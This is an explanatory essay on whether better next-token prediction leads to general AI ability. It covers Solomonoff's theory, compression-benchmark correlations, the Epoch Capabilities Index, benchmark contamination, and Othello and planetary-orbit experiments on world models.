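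The method never discards an unlikely explanation that still fits. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* shows why this is useful with a numerical example. One explanation has a probability of 95 percent and rules out a certain token. The other has a probability of 5 percent and gives that token a probability of 0.8. The token's weighted average probability is therefore 0.04. If the token appears, the loss is about 4.6 bits, whereas a predictor that had kept only the more likely explanation would have an infinite loss.

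Giving simple rules some weight from the start also makes it possible to learn them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates this with ravens. In a world with a million ravens, someone who starts by treating every proportion of black ravens as equally likely is only about 0.1 percent sure that all ravens are black after seeing 1,000 black ones. Someone who starts by giving the rule "all ravens are black" a 50 percent chance is about 99 percent sure after seeing only 100. Solomonoff's method gives some starting weight to every rule that a program can express.

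### The guarantee and its price

Suppose the data come from a source $\mu$ whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program for it. The source is one of the explanations in Solomonoff's sum, so the sum cannot be smaller than the source's own contribution:

$$M(x) \geq 2^{-K(\mu)} \mu(x) .$$

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* identifies this inequality as the core of the proof that the predictions converge. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns it into a bound on the loss:

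$$-\log_2 M(x) \leq -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu) .$$

If the source has a 1,000-bit program, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 1,000 bits more than a predictor that knew the source from the beginning. This limit covers the whole sequence, however long it is. After a million digits the average excess is at most 0.001 bits per digit. (The choice of programming language adds a constant.)

For a source without randomness, the bound also limits the number of mistakes. The error probability at each step, $1 - p$, is never more than $\ln(1/p)$, so the sum of these probabilities is at most about 0.69 times the program's length. A wrong guess requires the correct digit to have had a probability of one half or less. Each mistake therefore adds at least 0.5 to the sum, so there can be at most about 1.4 mistakes per bit of program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the same figure.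 A sequence with a 1,000-bit program can cause at most about 1,400 wrong guesses, even if it goes on forever.

No computer can run this predictor. To calculate $M(x)$ exactly, it would have to determine which programs eventually produce $x$ and which run forever without producing it, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do this. A computer can find more and more of the programs that contribute to $M(x)$, but it cannot determine how much weight the remaining ones would add.

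Every predictor with Solomonoff's guarantee is uncomputable, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), so a cleverer design cannot avoid this problem. Any predictor that a computer can run will fail on the sequence made by writing down, at each step, the digit that the predictor considers less likely. A short program can produce this sequence, since it needs only the predictor and one extra instruction, but the predictor gets every digit wrong.

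Solomonoff's theory is still the strongest formal reason to connect prediction with general learning. It describes a single method that has no built-in knowledge of any subject, yet learns every computable source from nearly as little data as the source's complexity allows. But the method learns only from the data it is given, and AIXI needs a further procedure to choose actions. The guarantee also does not apply to transformers, which adjust a fixed set of parameters rather than searching through all programs.

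### Understanding what produced the text

Sutskever made a similar but informal argument to the theory's. He claimed that a model must understand reality to predict the next token well, because it could not otherwise compress the statistics of text. In his 2023 interview with Patel, he applied this to the people who write the text. Their thoughts, feelings and ideas affect what they write, so he concluded that a model could infer them by learning to predict the next token.

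*AI and humanity's long conversation* includes a passage from a geometry proof with a missing point. The paragraph alone doesn't determine which point it is, but a reader who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain. If five points are equally likely, the prediction loss is 2.3 bits. For a reader who follows the proof and gives the correct point a probability of 99 percent, the loss is only about 0.01 bits. Statistics about which letters usually follow the word "point" cannot provide this certainty, because the answer depends on the steps of this particular proof.

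An early experiment supports a modest version of the claim. The New Atlantis describes how Alec Radford of OpenAI trained a model in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. He found that the model had also become very good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Nobody had designed it to do this, but a reviewer's mood affects which words come next. Mood is a fairly simple cause, though, and a model can recognise it without understanding why the customer was angry.

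Despite the success of language models, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2023 that they compute statistics over the "fossilized" outputs of human language and do not understand anything, because they lack world models. The compression argument cannot settle whether he is right, because it implies that world models would improve prediction but not that existing systems have them.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander answers the complaint that AI is "just a next-token predictor" by comparing training to evolution. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person solving an equation is not thinking about reproduction. Likewise, a model trained on prediction can end up using a method quite different from counting which token usually follows which.

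His example is an Anthropic study of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model tracks quantities such as the number of characters in the line along spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Prediction training produced this calculation without anyone programming it. But the calculation is narrow, and a model could contain thousands like it without being able to learn an unfamiliar subject.

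### Is human skill the ceiling?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model that learns from human writing can become more capable than the people who wrote it. He imagines a web page that lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and would have to factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder. Similarly, the researchers who wrote a scientific paper only had to report what happened, while a model predicting the text would have to know the result in advance.

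To predict human errors accurately, a model also has to distinguish the mistakes a particular writer will make from those they will avoid. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who reproduces all the mistakes of the person she plays but may be much less prone to error herself. Writers can also spend days on a passage, while the model has only a fixed number of internal steps to predict each token.

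AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses a medical example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case notes about a new disease. They record that a bat farmer had a cough and later developed a fever. A weak model predicts "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To predict the course of many such cases accurately, a model would need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had.

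Sutskever also argued to Patel that a model which has learned how people's characteristics affect their behaviour could extrapolate to an imaginary person with far greater insight than anybody in the data. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of ordinary people. This is the weakest step in his case, because a model may be able to write like wise people without being able to work out what a wiser person would discover.

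A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised a similar difficulty about chess. A model trained only on human games gets the lowest error by predicting human moves, including the bad ones, so a chess program built to win would beat it easily. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that the winner could be listed before the moves in each record. A user could then begin a new record with "white wins" and get stronger play than the data's average. The first commenter accepted that such a model might eventually beat the best human, but expected programs designed to win to be far more efficient. Predicting human play accurately may well require deep knowledge of chess, but the training does not reward the model for using that knowledge to find better moves.

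### From the perfect predictor to a trained one

Yudkowsky's examples show how difficult perfect prediction would be. A trained model is far from perfect, and it can lower its error in many ways that do not involve factoring large numbers. In a reply to Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play is extremely hard in theory because it would require breaking the encryption. But a player can ignore the encrypted message and still win a third of the time, so the game's difficulty is little evidence of the player's ability.

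Jan Kulveit, another researcher who replied, made the same point using lotteries. Some people try to predict the winning numbers, but the impossibility of the task reveals little about their minds. He also argued that humans and language models both have limited resources and must decide which predictions are worth making. The most efficient way to predict a systematic human error may be to imitate the process that causes it. Random errors may not be worth predicting at all.

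Christiano expected models to become much smarter than humans in the limit, and Kulveit agreed that the task has unlimited difficulty, so neither reply supports a fixed ceiling at the human level. They disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much that difficulty reveals about a model with limited training.

Christiano proposed investigating that question by asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then asking it to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second method works better, part of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people have written down. A few weeks earlier, Sutskever had said in Patel's interview that he thought models were bad at reasoning in several steps when they had to answer at once, but quite good when they could "think out loud". This fits Christiano's suggestion that early language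 models owed some of their skill to imitation. Later reinforcement learning, however, rewards steps that lead to correct answers, whether or not people wrote similar ones.

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that trained models generalise poorly, which might help to explain why they do better on tests than in real use. This is compatible with his earlier argument, which was about predicting the next token "well enough", but it suggests that today's models do not yet predict that well.

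### What the average hides

Most tokens take little thought to predict. Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on a reasoning step, and that a new model raises the probability of the correct token there from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on each of those tokens falls from 3.32 to 0.15 bits, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only about 0.003 bits.

The table compares this with two other changes. The first two rows are invented, and the third uses Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula.

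| Change | Tokens affected | Probability of the correct token | Fall in average error (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a reasoning step | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.003 |
| Better knowledge of common phrases and style | 1 in 2 | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.07 |
| A hundred times more compute than Chinchilla | all | 0.14 to 0.16 (typical) | 0.18 |

A slight improvement in style lowers the error more than 20 times as much as the reasoning step does. Two models with almost the same average error can therefore have very different abilities, and a large drop in error can come from changes that have little to do with reasoning.

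People who expect prediction to produce general ability can reply that a small average saving adds up over many tokens. Over Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, 0.003 bits per token comes to about 550 megabytes. A reasoning rule that saved this much and took far less space to store would shorten the total code, so an ideal compressor would include it. Gains from predicting style also run out eventually, and the remaining avoidable error should then depend increasingly on the difficult tokens.

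The first part of this reply assumes that training finds the shortest code. But training proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach a rule that only helps once all its parts are in place. It may also settle on a shortcut that covers most cases. The second part is hard to check because nobody knows precisely how much avoidable error is left. The two estimates of Chinchilla's minimum error differ by 0.13 nats, or about 0.19 bits, which is as much as the combined gain from nearly 60 abilities as valuable as the reasoning step in the table.

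Rare patterns are difficult even for Solomonoff's ideal predictor. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) studied sequences in which a simple rule determines only some of the digits. Their example is a sequence of film files, each labelled by whether the film is in colour. The labels follow a simple rule, but the files are extremely complex. The usual bound on errors covers the whole sequence, so it allows a huge number of them and does not guarantee that the predictor will learn the labels quickly.

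Earlier work found that the errors on such digits eventually approach zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some rules the sum of these errors grows without limit, though very slowly. The sum of the squared errors stays finite, but their bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the rule. For labels that a program can calculate within a fixed time limit, they prove a bound that grows only as a power of that length. They do not know whether the exponential bound for other rules can be improved. A short rule therefore doesn't guarantee fast learning when most of the data concern something else.

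Another comment on Yudkowsky's post describes the same problem in ordinary text. In the sentence "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya", people who want to test a model's knowledge care about "Kenya", but training gives just as much importance to predicting "rainy" and "capital". The commenter concluded that tests designed by humans underestimate language models, because the tests ignore most of what the models have learned to predict. This equal weighting also limits what average error can reveal about the abilities people care about, which is a reason to measure them separately.

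## Whether lower prediction error brings success on many tasks

A model can become extremely good at prediction without becoming general. GenCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, learned from four decades of past weather and gives probabilities for the weather up to 15 days ahead. It beat the leading conventional system, the ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2 percent of 1,320 measures, according to results its developers published in *Nature* in December 2024. AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind model, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a blind international test in 2020, its median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

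Neither model can translate a sentence or plan a journey, and more training on the same data would not change that. Whether lower prediction error brings success on many tasks therefore depends on what the model has to predict.

### Many tasks in one

Text, unlike weather records, contains the answers to many different tasks. The words "The French for cheese is" are followed by a translation, an exam question is followed by its answer, and a comment describing a computer program is followed by the program. A user can set a model any of these tasks by writing the first part and letting the model continue.

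Suppose that passages of kind $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of all tokens and that the model's average loss on them is $L_k$. The overall loss is then

$$L = \sum_k w_k L_k .$$

A model that improves in a general way can lower many of these losses at once. But the average can also fall while some of them rise. If chess records make up a thousandth of the text, the loss on them could rise by one bit per token, and a drop of 0.002 bits per token on the rest would still lower the average.

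Success on a task also differs from low loss on the relevant passages, because most tests mark a whole answer as right or wrong. If an answer requires 20 particular tokens and the model's loss on them averages 0.1 bits per token, it writes the full answer with probability $2^{-2}$, or 25 percent. Cutting the loss to 0.05 bits per token doubles that to 50 percent. But on a multiple-choice question, the model only has to rank the correct option first, so its loss can fall a lot without changing its score.

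### Compression and test scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely lower prediction error goes with success on tasks. It compared 31 publicly available models on 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems with fixed scoring rules. The benchmarks covered knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. The study tested 19 general-purpose models on all the benchmarks, but nine coding models and three mathematical ones only on those in their own field.

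The researchers measured prediction by the number of bits per character that each model would need to compress a text. Loss per token would not have been comparable across models, because they divide text into tokens differently. For each field, the researchers collected about 100 million characters of recent text that the models were unlikely to have been trained on: web pages for knowledge, Python programs for coding and research papers for mathematics. They also limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context, so that none had an advantage from receiving more of the preceding text.

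The correlation between average score and bits per character was −0.93, where −1 would mean a perfect straight line. A straight line fitted to the results predicted average scores with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 needed 0.612 bits per character on the web pages and averaged 51.1 percent on the knowledge tests, while the 70-billion-parameter version needed 0.527 bits and averaged 63.1 percent. Some other pairs fit the line less closely. Llama 2 13B and Yi-34B compressed the web pages almost equally well, at 0.581 and 0.572 bits, but Yi-34B scored about six points higher.

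The correlation clearly depended on the type of text. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, it strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when they replaced the web pages with textbooks. We would expect this from the formula above, because success on a task should depend mainly on the loss for related passages.

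A correlation between lower prediction error and higher task scores across models does not prove that better prediction caused the higher scores, because more compute and better data may improve both. Chinchilla and Gopher allow a closer comparison because they used the same training compute. Chinchilla predicted text better and scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, over seven points more than Gopher. But it was also trained on far more text, so prediction error was not the only difference between the two models.

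### A straight line or a curve?

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) first tried to replicate the earlier result with newer coding models on the same three Python benchmarks, but found no clear relationship between compression and scores. They suspected that the tests were at fault, because some models' pretraining data included practice questions, and other models could solve a problem but gave the answer in a format that the scoring program could not read.

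They therefore gave every model a short extra round of training on the same 4,995 examples, to teach it the answer format without teaching it new skills. On one benchmark, this cut StarCoder2-3B's empty answers from 136 to 1. They also widened the tests to several programming languages and to repairing, explaining and reasoning about code. They measured compression on 17 million characters of code from projects that began in 2024, after the models' training data ended.

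With these changes the relationship returned, but as a curve. The logarithm of the score rose in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.956. Equal improvements in compression therefore multiply the score by the same factor. If one improvement raises a score from 20 to 30 percent, the next equal improvement raises it to 45 percent. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier study covered only the end of this curve, which looks almost straight.

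The 20-token example has the same mathematical form, because the probability of a correct answer is $2^{-20L}$ and its logarithm falls in a straight line as the loss $L$ rises. The match is only approximate, since real programming tasks accept many solutions. Neither a straight line nor this curve can continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100 percent.

The relationship was also uneven within coding. It was strong for Python but weak for SQL, a database query language that appeared less often in the models' training data. On one multilingual benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model far outscored an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family because it was better at C and C++. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that compression is not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's coding ability.

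### Measuring a whole system

Both studies tested models on their own, but people increasingly use models with search engines, programs and other tools. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extended the compression measure to such systems. In this version, the sender and receiver of a compressed text share tools as well as a model, and a more capable system needs fewer bits to encode the text.

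In one experiment, a small language model needed 2.88 bits per byte to compress text in which every line ran backwards. It needed 0.74 when the encoder and decoder both had a tool that reversed the lines. In another, a program that listed the legal moves in a chess position reduced the number of bits needed to record a move from 9.8 to 6.5. On questions that required looking up facts, relevant documents reduced the average number of bits needed to encode the correct answer from 24.5 to 6.2, which typically makes that answer about 320,000 times more probable. Irrelevant documents reduced the average only to 21.5 bits.

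In these comparisons, the improvement came from the tools and documents, since the model stayed the same. A system can therefore become better at a task without its model becoming better at predicting ordinary text.

Counting bits can also show progress that test scores miss. If a system's chance of solving a problem rises from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-10}$, its score stays close to zero, but it has gained 90 bits. The size of the gain depends on the rules for counting bits, though. In a protein-design experiment, feedback from a checking program raised the success rate from 68 to 98 percent and shortened the average message from 403 bits to 28. Most of that reduction came from avoiding failures, because whenever the search failed, the sender had to spell out the whole protein, which took more than 1,000 bits. Qin and Zhang describe their experiments as small and exploratory, and warn against applying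 the figures to commercial systems.

### One score from many benchmarks

To judge whether models are improving across many tasks, researchers need to combine results from different tests. A simple average doesn't work well, because few models have results on all the same tests and old tests become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead uses a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. *Overview*, a page by Epoch AI, lists 41 benchmarks in the index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), they fall into five groups: coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and "agentic" tasks, which require a model to act over several steps.

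*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}} .$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, which is its ECI score. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. A computer program finds the values of all three that best fit the known results. Some models have scores on both an old benchmark and a new one. These scores link the two benchmarks, so the index can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

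Two benchmarks in the table, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is one of Chollet's puzzle tests.

| ECI score of the model | Expected score on WeirdML ($\alpha_b = 0.08$) | Expected score on ARC-AGI ($\alpha_b = 0.21$) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Equal differences may not represent equal practical gains. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete.

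The trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models is based on 13 models that each set a record on release. In data Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, the record rose from 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A straight line fitted to these records reaches about 165 in early September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166 according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so progress on the index had not noticeably slowed or accelerated.

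### Why scores rise together

A single index is useful only if models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. A January 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that benchmark scores are well correlated, even across different fields. The shared part of these scores, which statisticians call a common factor, is good evidence against the idea that each new model has merely learned to pass a few particular tests.

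The cause of a common factor is harder to determine. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that pupils differed in a general mental ability. Godfrey Thomson later showed that many small, independent abilities could produce the same pattern. If there were 1,000 unrelated skills and each test drew equally on a random half of them, any two tests would share about 250 skills. Their scores would have a correlation of about 0.5, even though nobody had a general ability. Dhar and colleagues trace the present debate over intelligence tests for AI back to this dispute.

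Language models can also improve at everything together because a company with more computing power can usually afford more text from every field and more people to improve its models. Scores in law and chemistry could then rise together even if learning law didn't help a model with chemistry, just as a richer school may get better results in every subject.

Results from specialised models suggest that the breadth of the training data is part of the explanation. In Huang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek Coder 33B averaged 52.0 percent on coding, far above Llama 2 70B's 30.4 percent, and it also compressed code better. But it scores only 96 on the ECI, compared with Llama 2 70B's 114. DeepSeek Coder is a language model that predicts code very well, but it has some of GenCast's narrowness because its training concentrated on code.

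Even among the leading general models, the ranking depends on the subject. Epoch AI scores mathematics and software engineering separately on the same scale. GPT-6 Astra has a higher overall score than Claude Fable 5.1 and leads in mathematics with 170, but it scores 164 in software engineering, below Fable's 167.

### Higher scores without better prediction

Test questions and their answers often end up on the internet, and from there in the training data. A model may then repeat a memorised answer, a problem known as contamination. To detect this, Huang and colleagues took the 20% of tokens in each test question to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. If even these probabilities were unusually high, the question was probably in the training data. By this test, Alibaba's Qwen models appeared to have been trained on practice questions from two mathematics benchmarks and test questions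 from one of them. Their mathematics scores were also higher than their compression predicted, so the researchers excluded them when calculating the correlation between the two.

Contamination remains a concern with the newest models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested whether the model could turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 percent on one benchmark. Because Astra's training data might have included information about the older vulnerabilities, OpenAI also tested it on two new benchmarks, one of which used vulnerabilities from June to August 2026.

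Practice with a type of question can also raise a model's score, even if the model has never seen the actual test. Huang and colleagues normally gave the models MMLU questions without the answer options and checked which answer each model rated most likely. When they included the options, as most tests do, Yi-6B's score rose from 45.8 to 64.0 percent, while Falcon-7B's fell from 41.9 to 27.7 percent. The models' weights, and therefore their compression of web pages, were the same in both versions. The researchers took the large gains as a sign that some developers had trained their models heavily on multiple-choice questions.

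Post-training has a much larger effect. Huang and colleagues studied only "base" models, which have gone through pretraining but not post-training, because post-training makes a model worse at predicting arbitrary text. Their correlation therefore doesn't apply directly to the assistants most people use. On the ECI, OpenAI's models rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 153 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. By the formula above, this would raise a model's expected score on ARC-AGI from about 2 percent to 84 percent. Over the same period, OpenAI's own measurements of prediction error on code, which are uncertain, hardly changed.

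Lower prediction error seems to raise scores when models go through similar training. Inferring lower prediction error from higher scores is much less reliable, because a rise in scores since 2024 may have little to do with better prediction.

### The tasks that nobody included

An index can only measure the tasks in it. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. It needs results between 0 and 1, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent. These rules are sensible for comparing models, but they favour tasks that models can already partly do. There is little reason to rank models with a test on which they all score zero, because it cannot show which is better.

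Dhar and colleagues illustrate the danger with an engineer who designs a robot to play handball and badminton. It excels at both but fails at polo, which was not in the tests. They also point out that, of two systems with the same average score, one might fail only on the hardest problems and the other on trivial ones, which would make the second much less dependable. They would therefore report both the average and how success changes with the difficulty of the task.

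Hendrycks and colleagues took another approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They asked whether a model could match a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability, based on a list that psychologists have developed over a century of testing people. Each area is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

GPT-5's scores were very uneven. It received all 10 points for mathematics and all 10 for reading and writing, but only 4 for visual processing. Like GPT-4, it received 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it has learned from new experience. The authors warn that a model with a total of 90 could still have a kind of amnesia if it scored 0 for storage. Adding up the points lets strengths in some areas make up for a missing ability in another, but a person who could remember nothing new would struggle in most jobs, however good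 they were at mathematics.

The equal weights are a choice, and a different list of abilities would give a different total. A profile of human abilities may also be a poor guide to what a machine needs, since software can look up notes that a person would have to remember. But the score of zero for memory storage does not depend on the weights.

This profile is compatible with a strong common factor, because a correlation depends on how models differ, and they don't differ in an ability they all lack. The scores for GPT-5 date from 2025, and the best ECI score has since risen by 16 points. We can't tell from that rise alone whether newer models are better at storing what they learn, because none of the index's five groups of benchmarks is devoted to memory.

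## Whether accurate predictors learn general rules or shortcuts

Suppose two programs add two-digit numbers. One adds in the ordinary way. The other adds each column separately and keeps only the last digit of each column's total, so it never carries. Both give 68 for 23 + 45, but for 27 + 45 the first gives 72 and the second gives 62. On a test without any carrying, both score 100 percent, even if every sum is new to them. If one sum in 100 requires carrying, the shortcut still scores 99 percent.

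The same problem arises with any predictor. If a rule and a shortcut give the same output for every familiar input, no score based on those inputs can distinguish them, whether it counts correct answers or measures log loss. Low prediction error and high benchmark scores therefore don't show how well a model would perform on inputs where the rule and the shortcut differ.

Whether neural networks learn general rules or shortcuts has been central to Gary Marcus's criticism of them since long before language models. In his book *The Algebraic Mind*, he describes a small network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. When it received 1111, it answered 1110. People usually infer the rule "copy the number", but the examples fit "copy every digit except the last, then write 0" equally well. Marcus argues that networks match patterns close to their training examples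 and fail on problems that need a rule that holds further away. Experiments can test whether this is also true of much larger models by examining a model's internal calculations or setting it tasks on which a shortcut would fail.

### The board inside a move predictor

In the board game Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over lines of the opponent's discs. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. The researchers then recovered the state of the board from the model's internal numbers using probes, small programs that learn to estimate a quantity from such numbers. When the researchers edited the internal numbers to represent a different board, the model predicted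 moves that were legal on the edited board.

One doubt was that the probes, which were fairly complex, might have computed the board themselves. Later research by Nanda and colleagues made this less likely. They recovered the board with over 99 percent accuracy using linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). This worked only when they labelled discs as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison on the original model. A linear probe classified 98.6 percent of squares correctly with these labels, but only 74.5 percent with black and white. The lower figure is no better than a probe could achieve knowing only which squares are occupied.

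The edited boards are the strongest part of this evidence, because they show that the model's predictions depend on the internal board. But models do not always make consistent use of a board that a probe can find. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested game-playing models on 15,000 new games and compared the true position, the position a probe recovered and the moves the model treated as possible. The true and recovered positions agreed significantly better with each other than either did with the model's moves. Models trained on random games did better than models trained on curated ones, possibly because random games contain more unusual positions, on which a shortcut fails.

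*MetaOthello* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly use "world model" for any internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. Othello-GPT has a world model in this sense. An experiment with planets addressed the separate question of whether a model can also use such a representation for tasks it was not trained on.

### From Kepler to Newton

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted the planets' positions very well, but they did not explain the motion or help with other problems. Isaac Newton later derived them from general laws of force and motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, has also learned something like Newton's laws.

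Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. Each coordinate became a token for one of 7,000 narrow bands between −50 and 50 astronomical units (one unit is the average distance from the Earth to the sun). A transformer with 109 million parameters trained on 20 billion of these tokens and learned to predict the next position.

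The model's predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems outside the training data. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved. At 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

The researchers then gave the model a new task that depends on the same physics. Newton's law of gravitation is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

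where $F$ is the force between the planet and the sun, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A model that had already worked out the masses and distances would need only a short calculation to find the force. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer, which means that they continued its training on a small amount of new data, so that it would output forces instead of positions. For the eight planets of our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1 percent of the points.

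The model predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple program that bases each prediction on the two most similar known cases. That program predicted the forces well, so the examples were sufficient for a learner that had the right information.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned the model to predict only the strength of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems, and then tested it on 1,000 others. They used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out which law best described the model's answers. They repeated this on five random samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was

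$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1)),$$

in which distance plays no part at all. Another was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Under Newton's law, by contrast, doubling the distance always cuts the force to a quarter. The same search recovered Newton's law from the comparison program's answers in all five samples.

This kind of search returns a formula even when the answers contain large errors. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that the model was not applying Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had learned five other laws.

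### Measuring how a model fills the gaps

Any small set of examples fits many rules. After 2, 4, 8, one person may continue with 16 because the numbers double, and another with 14 because the steps are 2, 4 and 6. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to choose when several fit the examples. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a predictor with a world model should have an inductive bias towards rules that depend on the state of that world, such as the position on a board.

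Their inductive bias probe tests this by giving the model many small, artificial tasks. In the Othello version, they randomly label each board 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences of moves, record its predictions for other sequences, and repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. Two sequences that reach the same board always have the same label, so a model that uses the board to learn the labels should apply what it learned from one sequence to the other.

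The probe has two measures. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that the sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat{m}(x)$ the fine-tuned model's prediction. Respecting state (R-IB) is the chance that two sequences with the same state receive the same prediction:

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr[\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')] .$$

Distinguishing state (D-IB) is the chance that two sequences with different states receive different predictions:

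$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr[\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')] .$$

A model that always answers 1 treats inputs with the same state alike but fails to distinguish different states, so both measures are necessary. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0. For orbits, where the state consists of continuous quantities, they compare the model's predictions with those of a program that is given the true state. The orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

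They also applied the probe to Othello and to a much simpler "lattice" problem, in which an object moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of up to five positions. The table gives results for a transformer and an LSTM, before and after pretraining on the sequences. The lattice figures are for five positions.

| Model | Lattice, respecting | Lattice, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
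|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, not pretrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The next move that the pretrained transformer rated most likely was legal every time on the lattice and 99.9 percent of the time in Othello. Yet the transformer was far from perfect on both measures, even on a line with five positions. In Othello, pretraining did not help it respect state and made it worse at distinguishing states.

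Further tests suggest that the models instead tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. Two different Othello boards can have exactly the same legal moves, and training a model only to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish them. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. A model fine-tuned to output the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

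This result can be reconciled with the earlier Othello studies. A probe that classifies 98.6 percent of squares correctly would get all 64 right only about 41 percent of the time if its errors were independent. A model can represent most of the board but lack the details that don't affect the next move.

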